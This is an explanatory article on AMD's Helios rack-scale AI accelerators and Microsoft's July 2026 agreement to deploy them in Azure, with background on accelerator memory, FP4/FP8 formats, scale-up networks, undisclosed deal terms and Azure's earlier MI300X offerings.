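# AMD's Helios AI racks in Microsoft Azure: the July 2026 agreement

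## What are AI accelerators, and why do clouds now buy them by the rack?

Helios is a cabinet-sized computer made by the American chip company AMD for training and running artificial-intelligence (AI) models. On 20 July 2026, AMD (2026) announced that Microsoft would deploy it in Azure, the Microsoft business that rents out computing power over the internet. Each Helios cabinet, or rack, holds 72 AI accelerators, which are chips that do many of an AI model's calculations at once. A few years earlier, clouds such as Azure bought accelerators in servers of eight. They changed because of the size of today's models and the speed at which data can move between chips.

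### What an accelerator does

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mostly of numbers called parameters or weights. It has billions or trillions of them, arranged in grids called matrices. Software turns text into lists of numbers and multiplies those lists by one matrix after another. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes a model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications".

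Multiplying a list of 10,000 numbers by a matrix of 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns takes 100 million multiplications, none of which depends on another's result. A general-purpose processor (CPU) can do only a small share of them at once. An accelerator has far more circuits for this job and is worse at most others. AMD and Nvidia call their accelerators graphics processing units (GPUs) because the design descends from chips for drawing images on a screen. In 2012, two $499 graphics cards were enough to train AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition model, in five to six days. That example comes from *The Hot Chip is a Rack* (2025), a Hot Chips conference tutorial that AMD, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia organized.

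Language models handle text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Kimi K3, a large model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, according to *Kimi K3*, a profile by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. The model uses the text so far to compute which token is likely to come next, adds a token to the text, and repeats the process.

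Training sets the model's parameters. Software runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the parameters a little after each batch to improve its predictions. Inference means running the finished model to produce answers, with the parameters fixed. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) contrast training, which takes weeks, with inference, which must answer users in seconds, and argue that a model's economic viability depends on the cost of inference. AMD says Microsoft's Helios racks are for inference.

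Inference has two stages. The accelerator first processes the whole prompt at once, and the speed of its arithmetic usually determines how long this takes. It then generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Ma and Patterson explain that memory is the limit in this second stage. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) lists prices of $3 per million tokens of new input and $15 per million tokens of output. The difference is consistent with output costing more to generate, though prices also depend on what customers will pay.

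### Why memory matters as much as arithmetic

To produce one token with a conventional model, the chip has to fetch all of the model's parameters from memory. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each (Patel and Singh, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026). Each accelerator in Nvidia's GB300 rack has 279 gigabytes of memory, with a reading speed (bandwidth) of 8 terabytes per second (Sul, Brown and colleagues, *Mixture-of-Kittens*, 2026). One pass through the parameters therefore takes 17.5 milliseconds, which limits a single conversation to about 57 tokens per second. At the arithmetic speed reported in *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), the multiplications would take less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the arithmetic circuits would be idle for nearly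 all of that time.

Operators fill the idle time by answering many users at once, so that one pass through the parameters yields a token for each of them. Memory limits how many users they can serve this way, because the accelerator also stores intermediate results, called the key-value cache, for every token of every conversation. For Llama 3 70B, Patel and Singh calculate that this cache takes up 1.3 gigabytes for a text of about 4,000 tokens and 43 gigabytes for one of 128,000. Once it holds the model's parameters, a chip with 279 gigabytes of memory has room for three conversations of 128,000 tokens.

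Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a stack of memory chips right beside the processor with a very wide connection to it. Stanford CS149's lecture *Mapping AI Applications to the AI Datacenter* (2025) gives the width of a CPU's memory connection as 64 bits and HBM's as 1,024. HBM4, the generation in Helios, doubles HBM's width to 2,048 bits. In Ma and Patterson's rough comparison, one 48-gigabyte HBM4 stack delivers 1,638 gigabytes per second, while a 64-gigabyte module of ordinary server memory delivers 51. HBM is expensive, and by their figures its cost per gigabyte rose 35% from 2023 to 2025. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that a shortage will last at least until the end of 2027.

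### Smaller numbers: FP8 and FP4

Developers can also shrink the parameters by storing each one in 8 or 4 bits instead of the usual 16, using formats called FP8 and FP4. Some of the bits record the number's scale and others record its digits, so using fewer bits leaves larger gaps between the values a format can represent. FP4 has only sixteen bit patterns, which represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives.

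On its own that would be too crude for most models. *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues, 2023) solves the problem by giving every block of 32 numbers a shared multiplier, an extra 8-bit value that scales the whole block up or down. Engineers from Microsoft, AMD and Nvidia helped write the standard. The multiplier adds a quarter of a bit per number. Without it, a trillion parameters take 1,000 gigabytes in FP8 and 500 in FP4, since a byte is 8 bits. With it, the totals are as follows.

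| Format | Bits per parameter | One trillion parameters | 279-gigabyte accelerators needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16 | 2,000 GB | 8 |
| FP8 with shared scale | 8.25 | 1,031 GB | 4 |
| FP4 with shared scale | 4.25 | 531 GB | 2 |

The size of Kimi K3 is a check on this arithmetic. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1.49 terabytes at 4.25 bits each. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the files Moonshot published take up 1.56 terabytes. The difference is small because Moonshot kept only some parts of the model, such as those that relate tokens to one another, at higher precision.

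Halving the bits halves the data to fetch for each token and also speeds up the arithmetic. AMD rates Helios at about twice as many operations per second in FP4 as in FP8. Using fewer bits also reduces accuracy, by an amount that depends on what the developer compresses. Patel and Singh report that parameters can be compressed to three or four bits with minimal loss. The intermediate values a model computes are harder to compress, because a few of them can be around a hundred times larger than the rest. Moonshot chose 4-bit parameters and 8-bit intermediate values for Kimi K3, and trained the model with those formats in place.

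### Splitting a model over many chips

Six accelerators with 279 gigabytes of memory each could hold the files of Kimi K3. But Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more, joined by fast links, partly to make room for users' key-value caches. Spreading the model out also lets many chips read their share of the parameters at the same time, so the speed is not limited by a single chip's bandwidth. The chips then have to exchange results constantly, and how much they exchange depends on how the developer divides the model among them.

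Microsoft and Nvidia split Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model they trained in 2021, across GPUs in two ways at once. According to the Hot Chips tutorial, each copy of the model occupied 280 GPUs in 35 servers. Every server held three of the model's 105 layers and passed its output to the next server. Within a server, each of the eight GPUs held a slice of every matrix. Each GPU could compute only part of a result, so the eight had to combine their parts before any could continue. Splitting matrices requires a much faster connection than splitting layers. For systems of late 2026, the tutorial gives the requirement as 1.8 terabytes per second in each direction with delays under a microsecond, compared with 200 gigabytes per second for passing output between layers.

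Many newer models add another kind of traffic. In a "mixture of experts" model, most of the parameters belong to separate blocks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Kimi K3 activates 16 of its 896 experts, so it uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but when the experts are on different chips, each token's data has to travel to the right chips and back, layer after layer.

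Data centers connect accelerators through two networks. The scale-up network links a limited group of accelerators so tightly that they can work as one machine. *NUNA* (2026) describes it as a shared memory with a single address space, meaning that one chip can read another's memory directly. The scale-out network, usually Ethernet or InfiniBand, joins these groups into a cluster of any size but is much slower. In Nvidia's GB300 systems, a GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second over the scale-up network and 100 over the scale-out network, according to Sul and colleagues.

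### From eight accelerators to 72

For years the scale-up group was a single server. Azure's ND H100 v5, for example, links eight Nvidia GPUs within a server, according to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood. Putting more servers into a rack did not enlarge the group. The Hot Chips tutorial shows Azure racks from 2024 with 32 of AMD's MI300X accelerators, in four servers of eight. Traffic between those servers ran over the scale-out network, which gave each GPU a ninth of the bandwidth it had within its server. According to *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026), this hierarchy works well as long as little data crosses between servers, but becomes increasingly inefficient for today's large models.

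Nvidia's NVL72 racks extend the group to 72 GPUs. The GB300 version has 18 trays of four GPUs each and nine trays of switches. Every GPU links directly to each of the 18 switch chips, so it can reach any other GPU through a single switch. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* defines such a rack as one whose accelerators "behave more like a single large machine than a cluster". Helios has the same basic layout, with 72 accelerators in 18 trays, according to AMD (2026). The industry calls these products rack-scale systems, meaning cabinets of accelerators, processors and switches that the maker designs and sells as one computer.

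Plain copper cable is the cheapest and most reliable way to connect chips, and it uses little power, but at current speeds it carries a signal only about a meter, according to the Hot Chips tutorial. Optical links reach much further but cost more. A rack holds roughly the largest group of chips that short copper cables can connect, and the cables, switches and liquid cooling have to fit together inside it. A cloud company that wants 72 accelerators in one group therefore cannot easily build it from ordinary servers.

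Not every job needs such a group. *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026) notes that operators commonly split a model across only four or eight GPUs for inference. Software can also fail to make good use of the faster network. When Sul and colleagues tested existing programs for training mixture-of-experts models on NVL72 racks, a simple baseline beat every specialized alternative in nearly half of the configurations, because the programs assumed the older layout. Their rewritten version raised training speed by 41% in a production run on 512 GPUs. That result concerns training on Nvidia hardware, but it suggests that part of a rack's value depends on software written for it.

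### The cloud and the companies

The main buyers of these racks include the hyperscalers, the few companies that run cloud data centers at the largest scale, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. They group their data centers into geographic regions, and a given type of machine may be available in one region but not another. Customers mostly rent virtual machines (VMs), each a share of a physical computer that behaves like a separate machine. One of the VM types that Microsoft (2026) announced alongside the Helios agreement has 176 processor cores and up to almost 4 terabytes of memory. Other customers pay for a finished service, such as a model billed by the token.

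Cloud companies also use their own data centers. AMD's announcement lists Microsoft among the users of Azure's Helios racks, along with Microsoft's AI customers and the Azure AI services. The number of racks a cloud company installs is therefore a poor guide to how much capacity outsiders can rent.

Nvidia dominates the accelerator market, and Patel and Singh cite a forecast that its share will be 70–75% through the end of the decade. Nvidia sells complete racks as well as chips, and its next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, competes directly with Helios.

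AMD, which has long made processors for PCs and servers, is the challenger. Its accelerators are called Instinct and its server processors are called EPYC. In *Helios marks AMD's biggest AI infrastructure push yet* (Singal, 2026), the analyst Pareekh Jain says Helios is AMD's first complete AI rack after years of selling the chips separately.

Microsoft buys accelerators from both companies and rents out computers that contain them. It also designs its own chips, including the Cobalt 200, a server processor it has begun to offer Azure customers in an early preview. Microsoft is therefore a customer of AMD, a sales channel for its chips and, in part, a competitor.

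## What did AMD and Microsoft agree in July 2026, and what did they not disclose?

AMD and Microsoft described the agreement in two texts published on 20 July 2026. AMD (2026) issued a press release quoting both chief executives, Lisa Su of AMD and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI business, wrote a post for the company's blog. Neither text includes the contract, so outsiders know the terms only as the companies described them.

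### The four parts of the deal

AMD's release covers four things:

- Microsoft will deploy Helios racks in Azure for inference on "frontier" models, meaning the most capable models of the day.
- Azure will add two VM series that run on Venice, AMD's sixth-generation EPYC server processor. HDv2 is for AI agents and data preparation, and HXv2 is for chip design.
- Azure will make wider use of AMD's Pensando data processing units (DPUs), chips that take networking and storage work off the main processor.
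- The two companies will integrate AMD's chips with Azure Boost, Microsoft's own system for offloading that kind of work.

Guthrie's post for Microsoft lists HDv2, HXv2 and ND MI455X v7 as "upcoming" Azure products. Customers are to rent Helios capacity through the ND MI455X v7 VM series, which AMD's release does not name. Guthrie does not mention Pensando. Some press coverage mixed up the products. The Stack, for example, reported that Helios racks would power all three VM series. By Guthrie's account, only ND MI455X v7 runs on Helios, and the specifications he gives for the other two include no accelerators.

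AMD says Microsoft "will deploy" Helios and "ramp" it "at scale", but does not say that Microsoft has ordered or bought anything. In a companion blog post, AMD (2026) describes Microsoft as "adopting" the racks. This wording could equally describe a firm order for a fixed number of racks or a framework under which Microsoft orders racks as it needs them.

The decision probably predates the announcement. Prickett Morgan (2026), in *Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters*, wrote that AMD and Nvidia had long since sold every GPU and CPU they could make for the rest of 2026. If that is right, Microsoft must have reserved any racks due in 2026 well before July. AMD launched Helios at its annual Advancing AI event, three days after the announcement.

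### Inference, and for whom

AMD says the Azure deployment "will use Helios for inference workloads", though it describes Helios as a platform for "large-scale AI training and inference". It also says that builders of frontier models "can now" use AMD-powered infrastructure in Azure to train and serve models. StorageReview's *Microsoft Will Ramp AMD's Helios Rack-Scale AI Platform at Scale on Azure* treats this as part of what the new deal will bring. But AMD had not yet shipped any Helios racks, so "now" more plausibly refers to the older AMD accelerators already in Azure. Neither text rules out training on Helios later. The hardware can do it, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the contract limits its use.

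Microsoft is one of the three users AMD lists, and it would run the models behind its own products on the racks. On Microsoft's 29 July earnings call (Microsoft, 2026), Nadella said that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's AI assistant for office work, had more than 30 million paid seats. He also described a growing family of in-house models called MAI. Neither company has said which of these models will run on Helios.

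AMD does not name the AI customers. They are presumably companies that rent machines to run their own models, and ND MI455X v7 is the obvious product for them. OpenAI buys Azure capacity on a very large scale, but nothing in either text connects it to these racks.

The Azure AI services include Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, which had 100,000 customers in July 2026. AMD also mentions Foundry's Managed Compute option, which lets businesses deploy their own AI workloads.

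AMD and Microsoft did not say how they will divide the racks among the three, so ND MI455X v7 could stay scarce even if the deployment is very large. A business that pays Foundry by the token may never learn which company's chip produced its answer.

### What AMD promised about timing

The only date in either text is in AMD's release, where AMD says its first Helios shipments, including Microsoft's, will go out in the second half of 2026. That gave AMD until the end of December to start shipping. It set no date for finishing, or for when Microsoft would have racks in operation. NAND Research summarized the plan as Microsoft deploying Helios from the second half of 2026, which is a stronger claim, because a cloud company has to install and test a rack after receiving it. The first racks were running at Microsoft by early November, according to *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量* (杨, 2026).

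About half of the release is a "cautionary statement", in which AMD labels as forward-looking its statements about the availability, timing and expected benefits of its products, and about the expanded collaboration with Microsoft. AMD cites the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a US law that protects companies from some investor lawsuits over predictions that turn out wrong, provided they label the predictions as such and warn of the risks. The risks AMD lists include memory supply, manufacturing yields, the loss of a significant customer and "uncertainties involving the ordering and shipment of AMD's products". AMD adds that its statements "speak only as of the date" of the release.

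An investor would find it hard to hold AMD to the shipping date. If racks arrive late, Microsoft's rights depend instead on its contract with AMD, which may well contain firm delivery dates and penalties. Such warnings are routine, so this one is not a sign that AMD had particular doubts about the deal. AMD attached one to its agreement with the AI company Anthropic, announced the same week, and Microsoft opened its July earnings call with a similar one.

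### What the companies left out

The table lists the main terms a buyer, investor or competitor would want to know. It draws on the two July texts, the companies' replies to reporters, and their results and prepared remarks to investors up to 4 August.

| Term | What AMD and Microsoft said |
|---|---|
| Number of racks or accelerators | Only "at scale" |
| Electrical power of the deployment | Nothing |
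| Price or total value | Nothing; AMD declined to comment |
| Length of the contract | Nothing beyond "long-term strategic partnership" |
| Azure regions that will have Helios | Nothing |
| Launch date of the VMs | Only "upcoming" |
| Rental price of the VMs | Nothing |
| Accelerators and memory in each ND MI455X v7 VM | Nothing |
| Exclusivity | Nothing, though each company also works with the other's competitors |
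| Shares or warrants | Nothing |

Guthrie gave processor cores, memory and network speed for the HDv2 and HXv2 VM series. For ND MI455X v7, he wrote only that it suits "reasoning, search and agentic workloads" and should offer strong performance and efficiency, which was not enough detail for a customer to plan a purchase.

*AMD Expands Microsoft Foothold With New Azure AI Deal* (Harris, 2026) reports that an AMD spokesman declined to discuss the deal's scale or financial terms, and that a Microsoft spokesperson referred Harris to the two published texts. The Stack asked Microsoft how many racks it was buying and how much power they would draw, but had not received an answer by publication.

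The companies' reports to investors over the next two weeks did not supply the missing details. On Microsoft's July call, Nadella mentioned Helios in half a sentence. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said that capital spending had reached $41 billion in the quarter, about two thirds of it on short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs. She did not break down that share, roughly $27 billion, by supplier. In the release attached to its second-quarter results, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 4 August, AMD (2026) again described Helios as going into Azure "at scale" but gave no figure. In the previous item of the same list, AMD put Anthropic's planned deployment at up to 2 gigawatts.

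Companies often state the size of AI deals in gigawatts because electricity limits how many chips a data center can run. In AMD's *Q2 2026 Advanced Micro Devices Inc Earnings Call* (2026), Su described "gigawatt scale" deployments with OpenAI and Meta and gave a figure in gigawatts for Anthropic, but said only "at scale" for Microsoft. She called all of these "commitments", a firmer word than any in the July release. AMD was clearly willing to publish sizes when its customers agreed. Microsoft's order may be smaller than the others, or Microsoft may not want competitors and suppliers to know its plans.

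AMD and Microsoft did not mention shares, and their agreement is more likely an ordinary purchase than one that gives Microsoft a stake in AMD. AMD's deal with OpenAI lets OpenAI acquire up to 10% of AMD's stock if it meets certain conditions, and NAND Research reports that AMD committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. AMD made both arrangements public, so it would probably also have disclosed a stake of similar size for Microsoft. This is an inference from those two deals, and neither AMD nor Microsoft has confirmed it.

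### Outside guesses at the size

Prickett Morgan expected the deal to cover "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" and to be worth $5 billion to $10 billion, but he did not explain how he arrived at either number.

Forkast estimates the price of a rack at $5 million to $5.5 million. At that price, the $5 billion to $10 billion in his guess would buy between about 900 and 2,000 racks. With 72 accelerators in each, those racks would hold roughly 65,000 to 144,000 accelerators, fewer than the "hundreds of thousands" he guessed. Buying 200,000 accelerators would require nearly 2,800 racks and cost $14 billion to $15 billion.

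The figures of $10 billion and 200,000 accelerators could still both be right if Microsoft pays much less than Forkast's price. Each rack would have to cost about $3.6 million. A buyer of Microsoft's size can expect a discount, but a third off would be steep for a product in short supply. Forkast's rack price is itself an estimate, so this calculation cannot establish the size of the deal.

### Was Microsoft the first hyperscaler to commit to Helios?

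StorageReview wrote that the deal made Microsoft "the first hyperscaler to publicly commit to Helios at scale", but neither company claimed this. Nadella said on the July call that Microsoft would be "among the first cloud providers" to deploy Helios and its Nvidia counterpart, Vera Rubin.

Oracle has the strongest claim to have committed to Helios before Microsoft. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, AMD (2025) reported that Oracle's cloud would offer "the first publicly available AI supercluster" built on the Helios design. The planned initial deployment, in the third quarter of 2026, was 50,000 accelerators, which would fill about 700 racks. Oracle's public commitment was more definite than Microsoft's and came more than eight months earlier.

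Meta had also committed before Microsoft did. The Stack described Microsoft as joining Meta and OpenAI as a large-scale buyer of Helios, and noted that the extra-wide rack follows a standard Meta designed. ITPro's *AMD adds Microsoft to its growing roster of Helios customers* likewise listed Meta, OpenAI, Oracle and the server maker HPE as earlier customers. Su told investors in May 2026 that the work with OpenAI and Meta was going "really well".

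Whether StorageReview was right therefore depends on what "hyperscaler" means. Some people use the word for the three largest public clouds, Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's, and in that sense the claim holds up. Three days after the Microsoft announcement, AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) named nine AI labs and cloud providers that had chosen Helios. Neither Amazon nor Google was among them, although the list ended with "and others".

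AMD uses "hyperscaler" more broadly. On the August call, Su listed Oracle as one, along with Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Google, so by her usage Oracle was first. Meta qualifies if the term depends only on the size of a company's data centers, but not if a hyperscaler has to rent them out, since Meta builds mostly for its own products. StorageReview could still argue that 50,000 accelerators is too few to count as "at scale", but Microsoft has given no number, so there is no evidence that its commitment is larger.

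### How analysts and the press read the deal

AMD's share price rose nearly 2% on the day, to $503.57, according to Harris. Most commentators saw the deal as good for AMD but noted that figures were missing. Kampman (2026), in *Microsoft will deploy AMD's Helios rack-scale AI accelerator 'at scale' on Azure*, pointed out that the companies had not given the deal's size in watts or dollars, unlike with AMD's OpenAI and Meta deals. Sweezy (2026), in *AMD Scores Major Azure AI Win With New Microsoft Infrastructure Deal*, observed that the effect on AMD's revenue was hard to estimate without volumes or financial terms.

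Others focused more on the customer. StorageReview called the deal the "clearest signal yet" that Helios was becoming a production alternative to Nvidia's racks. Constellation Research's *AMD launches Helios, lands Microsoft Azure deal* said winning such deals was "critical" for AMD, and Singal presented the early Microsoft deployment as part of AMD's effort to become a credible alternative to Nvidia. Microsoft has engineers who can test a system thoroughly, and it can buy from Nvidia instead, so its choice is some evidence in Helios's favor even without a disclosed figure. But in July no customer had yet run Helios in production, and a plan to deploy it could not show how well it would work.

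The Decoder's *Nvidia's grip on AI chips weakens as Microsoft turns to AMD* made the strongest claim in its headline, but the article noted that Nvidia still had considerable pricing power. Harris reports that in the latest quarters available at the time, AMD's data center business had revenue of $5.8 billion and Nvidia's had $75.2 billion. At those rates, a $10 billion deal, the top of Prickett Morgan's range, would equal about five months of AMD's data center revenue and about 12 days of Nvidia's.

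## How has Azure used AMD accelerators before?

Azure has had AMD accelerators since 2020, but only the MI300X became an AI product that customers could rent. Microsoft launched it in 2024, used it to run OpenAI's models and its own Copilot assistants, and still offered it in November 2026. AMD released newer accelerators in the meantime, including the MI325X and the MI355X, but Azure seems never to have rented out either.

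### Graphics and early clusters

Azure first used an AMD accelerator for graphics. Its NVv4 VMs, which became generally available in 2020, used the Radeon Instinct MI25, mainly to run Windows desktops that employees reached over the internet. Each MI25 had 16 gigabytes of memory, and Azure could divide one among up to eight VMs because an office desktop needs only a small part of a GPU.

Microsoft and AMD began working together on AI in 2020 with a small cluster of MI50 accelerators, according to *Microsoft and AMD Extend AI Collaboration at Build*, a report by the technology site TechArena on a joint talk in May 2024. In May 2022, Microsoft announced that it would train large AI models on clusters of AMD's MI200 series, and called itself the first public cloud to do so.

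The MI200 clusters do not seem to have become a regular product. Nidhi Chappell, who oversaw Azure's AI infrastructure, said in the 2024 talk that Microsoft had until then offered customers only Nvidia machines.

### The ND MI300X v5

Microsoft announced a preview of the ND MI300X v5 VM series in November 2023 and made it generally available on 21 May 2024, according to AMD (2024). Each VM has eight MI300X accelerators in one server. *Introducing the new Azure AI infrastructure VM series ND MI300X v5* (Charest, 2024) lists 1.5 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory per VM, or 192 gigabytes per accelerator.

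The MI300X's main selling point was its 192 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H100, which Azure also rented out in servers of eight, had 80. Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, so it fits on one MI300X but needs two H100s. The MI300X then has 52 gigabytes left, enough for the key-value cache of one 128,000-token conversation. The two H100s have only 20 gigabytes left between them, which is too little for that cache.

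A single MI300X has a memory bandwidth of 5.3 terabytes per second, though Charest gives that figure for the whole VM. At that bandwidth, one pass through Llama 3 70B takes about 26 milliseconds, compared with 17.5 on the newer Nvidia GB300.

AMD supplied only the accelerators in the server. The main processors were Intel's Sapphire Rapids, as Tom's Hardware's *An EPYC Miss?* pointed out, even though AMD makes competing processors. The network cards came from Nvidia and gave each accelerator an InfiniBand link to other servers of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second.

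The VMs were hard to get at first. They were available in two Azure regions, Canada Central and Sweden Central. In comments on Charest's post, two users quoted nearly identical replies from Azure support refusing them capacity because of "high demand". Two others suggested renting from TensorWave, a smaller cloud company, instead. A few comments are weak evidence of a shortage, but Charest also wrote that Microsoft had built these machines for its own AI services, which probably got priority.

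### What Microsoft ran on the MI300X

AMD said in May 2024 that the new machines were running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the Azure OpenAI Service, which businesses use to access OpenAI's models. Charest said Microsoft had also optimized GPT-4 Turbo for the machines.

In Charest's post, Jason Henderson, who led product management for Office 365, said the VMs had delivered "impressive performance results" for Copilot. He described them as part of the infrastructure behind Copilot chat in Microsoft 365, Copilot in Word and Copilot in Teams meetings. Copilot therefore used the MI300X, but Henderson did not say that any of these features ran mainly on it. Chappell said her team was using the MI300X for Azure's AI services, which transcribed 54 million hours of Teams meetings a month. According to TechArena, she did not say how much of the work AMD's accelerators did.

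Both companies also said the MI300X was good value. Microsoft promised "unprecedented cost-performance" for running models like GPT-4 in *Unleashing innovation*, a post from the same conference. Constellation Research reported that Guthrie told analysts AMD's accelerators were the most cost-effective GPUs available, based on Microsoft's experience with its Azure AI service. His opinion carries some weight because Microsoft also ran large numbers of Nvidia GPUs and could compare the two. But Microsoft was launching a product that week, and it gave no prices or measurements to support his claim.

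The first outside customer AMD named was Hugging Face, which hosts open models (models whose parameters anyone can download). AMD said Hugging Face had moved its models to the new VMs in a month. Charest reported that the models ran two to three times as fast as on AMD's MI250, from the older MI200 series. That shows progress between AMD generations, but a customer choosing between AMD and Nvidia would have needed a comparison with the H100.

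Microsoft did make such a comparison in April 2025, though only in general terms. *Accelerating DeepSeek Inference with AMD MI300* (lupickup, 2025), a post on its Foundry blog by a Microsoft employee writing under a username, reported "competitive performance" with Nvidia hardware after months of joint work with AMD on the software. The models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 from a Chinese AI company, suited the MI300X well because of their size. Each has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 670 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. That is less than half the memory of an ND MI300X v5 VM, but about as much as a server of eight H100s can hold.

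### The accelerators Azure passed over

AMD followed the MI300X with the MI325X in late 2024 and the MI355X in 2025. In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) described the MI300X as available "today" and the MI455X as coming to Azure, and listed no AMD accelerator in between. AMD's page for customers who want to try its accelerators in Azure, *AI Infrastructure Without Compromise, Built for Boundless Ambition*, names only the MI300X. Azure's names for its AMD machines also go from ND MI300X v5 to ND MI455X v7, and the v6 machines use Nvidia chips.

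As of June 2025, Microsoft had placed small orders for AMD's MI355X, according to *AMD Advancing AI*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025). They wrote that Microsoft was the only hyperscaler "staying on the sidelines" and described its repeat orders from AMD as a continuing disappointment. They also reported that Oracle was planning to deploy 30,000 MI355Xs and that Amazon was making its first serious purchase of AMD accelerators.

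Chen and colleagues did not report Microsoft's reasons, but their assessment of the MI355X suggests that its weakness on the largest models was one. AMD marketed a rack of 128 MI355Xs as a rack-scale system, but it was 16 separate servers of eight. Accelerators in different servers could exchange only 50 gigabytes per second, while those in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack could exchange 900. Chen and colleagues considered the MI355X competitive with Nvidia's eight-GPU servers for small and medium models, partly because it cost a third less to own and run. For the largest models, they expected Nvidia's rack to be the better choice even after accounting for cost. Microsoft was running OpenAI's largest models, so it had more reason than most cloud providers to care about this weakness.

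That cannot be the whole explanation, because other large customers bought the MI355X despite the same limitation. Financial incentives may have played a part. Chen and colleagues reported that AMD was encouraging cloud providers to buy its accelerators by promising to rent some back for its own software development. They named Amazon and Oracle among the providers with such deals, but not Microsoft.

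They also wrote that Microsoft was leaning towards AMD's next generation, the MI400 series, which would connect 72 accelerators. The Helios agreement 13 months later confirmed this, and it fits the idea that Microsoft was waiting for a larger scale-up group.

### Renting an MI300X in 2026

In November 2026, Azure customers could rent the MI300X in two ways. The ND MI300X v5 VM was still available, and Microsoft recommends it for teams that train models or want full control of the software. The other option was Foundry Managed Compute, in which Microsoft runs an open model for the customer on dedicated accelerators.

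Microsoft's *Announcing Foundry Managed Compute* (2026) explains how the service works. The customer chooses a model, a type of accelerator and a template, which sets the software, the number of accelerators and the longest text the model can handle. Azure then reserves the hardware, loads the model and provides an endpoint, a web address to which the customer's programs send requests. Microsoft also installs security updates while the model is running.

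A customer with heavy traffic can run several copies of the model behind one endpoint. Azure then tries to send requests that begin with the same text to the same copy, which can start answering sooner because it has already computed the key-value cache for that text.

Managed Compute also lets customers rent less than a whole server. An ND VM always comes with eight accelerators, and the customer pays for all of them even if the model needs only one. Managed Compute assigns one, two, four or eight to each copy of a model and charges for those by the hour.

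Foundry Managed Compute opened as a preview in June 2026 with two Nvidia accelerators, the A100 and the H100, while AMD's MI300X was "coming soon". The service became generally available on 20 November with more than 150 models, according to *Serve open models in production with Foundry Managed Compute* (Bableshwar, 2026). By then customers could choose the MI300X, the only AMD option, or one of three Nvidia accelerators. Bableshwar's worked example runs DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on four MI300Xs.

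In June, Microsoft listed the MI300X and the H100 at the same price, $7.91 per hour. Since the MI300X has 2.4 times the memory, each gigabyte costs about 4 cents an hour on the MI300X and 10 cents on the H100. Running Llama 3 70B at 16 bits would take one MI300X, at $7.91 an hour, or two H100s, at $15.82. But according to the specifications that Chen and colleagues give, two H100s have about 50% more arithmetic speed than one MI300X, so the MI300X is not necessarily cheaper per token.

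Some smaller clouds rented out the MI300X for less than Azure did. In June 2025, Chen and colleagues found them charging $2.50 to $3 per hour, roughly a third of Azure's price a year later. Part of the difference pays for Microsoft's management of the software, and rental prices may have risen during that year.

The largest known customer is AT&T. Microsoft (2026) reported in July that AT&T had used about 530 GPUs through Managed Compute, 430 of them MI300Xs, to develop a family of language models for the telecoms industry. Microsoft had listed the MI300X as "coming soon" seven weeks earlier, so AT&T presumably had early access. At the June list price, running 430 MI300Xs around the clock would cost about $2.5 million a month.

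AT&T used three open models, mostly to prepare and generate training text. One of them, Microsoft's Phi-4, processed around 700 billion tokens a month. Microsoft puts the savings at "tens of millions of dollars" compared with using frontier models for the same job. The savings came from choosing smaller, open models and would have been possible on Nvidia GPUs too. Microsoft did not say how AT&T divided the work between AMD and Nvidia chips.

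### The Signal65 evaluation

In its November post, Microsoft cited a "third-party evaluation" of the MI300X on Managed Compute by Signal65, a company that tests products for the technology industry. Vendors often commission such tests, and the term "third-party" doesn't rule out that Microsoft or AMD paid for this one.

Signal65 used models from three open families: OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma, and GLM from the Chinese company Z.ai. It had working endpoints 14 to 24 minutes after starting each deployment, without tuning the software that runs the models. Microsoft's instructions for the preview version, *Deploy open-source models with managed compute (Preview)*, give a typical time of 10 to 15 minutes and warn that larger models can take longer. Signal65's times were near or above the top of that range, but short compared with the days or weeks a company might need to set up its own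 servers.

Deployment time depends largely on how quickly Azure's systems find free accelerators, copy the model's files and start the software, so it is a poor measure of how fast an MI300X runs the model. The lack of tuning is more relevant to AMD, because customers have often worried that its accelerators need extra software work. But in Managed Compute, Microsoft has done that work in advance by preparing a template for each model.

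Microsoft also reported "strong results" for performance, cost per session and the number of AI agents the accelerators could support. The tests covered coding, document analysis and chat. Microsoft's summary gives no figures for these results and no comparison with an Nvidia accelerator. A customer could conclude from it that the MI300X runs popular open models without trouble, but not that it runs them more cheaply than an H100.

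### From eight accelerators to 72

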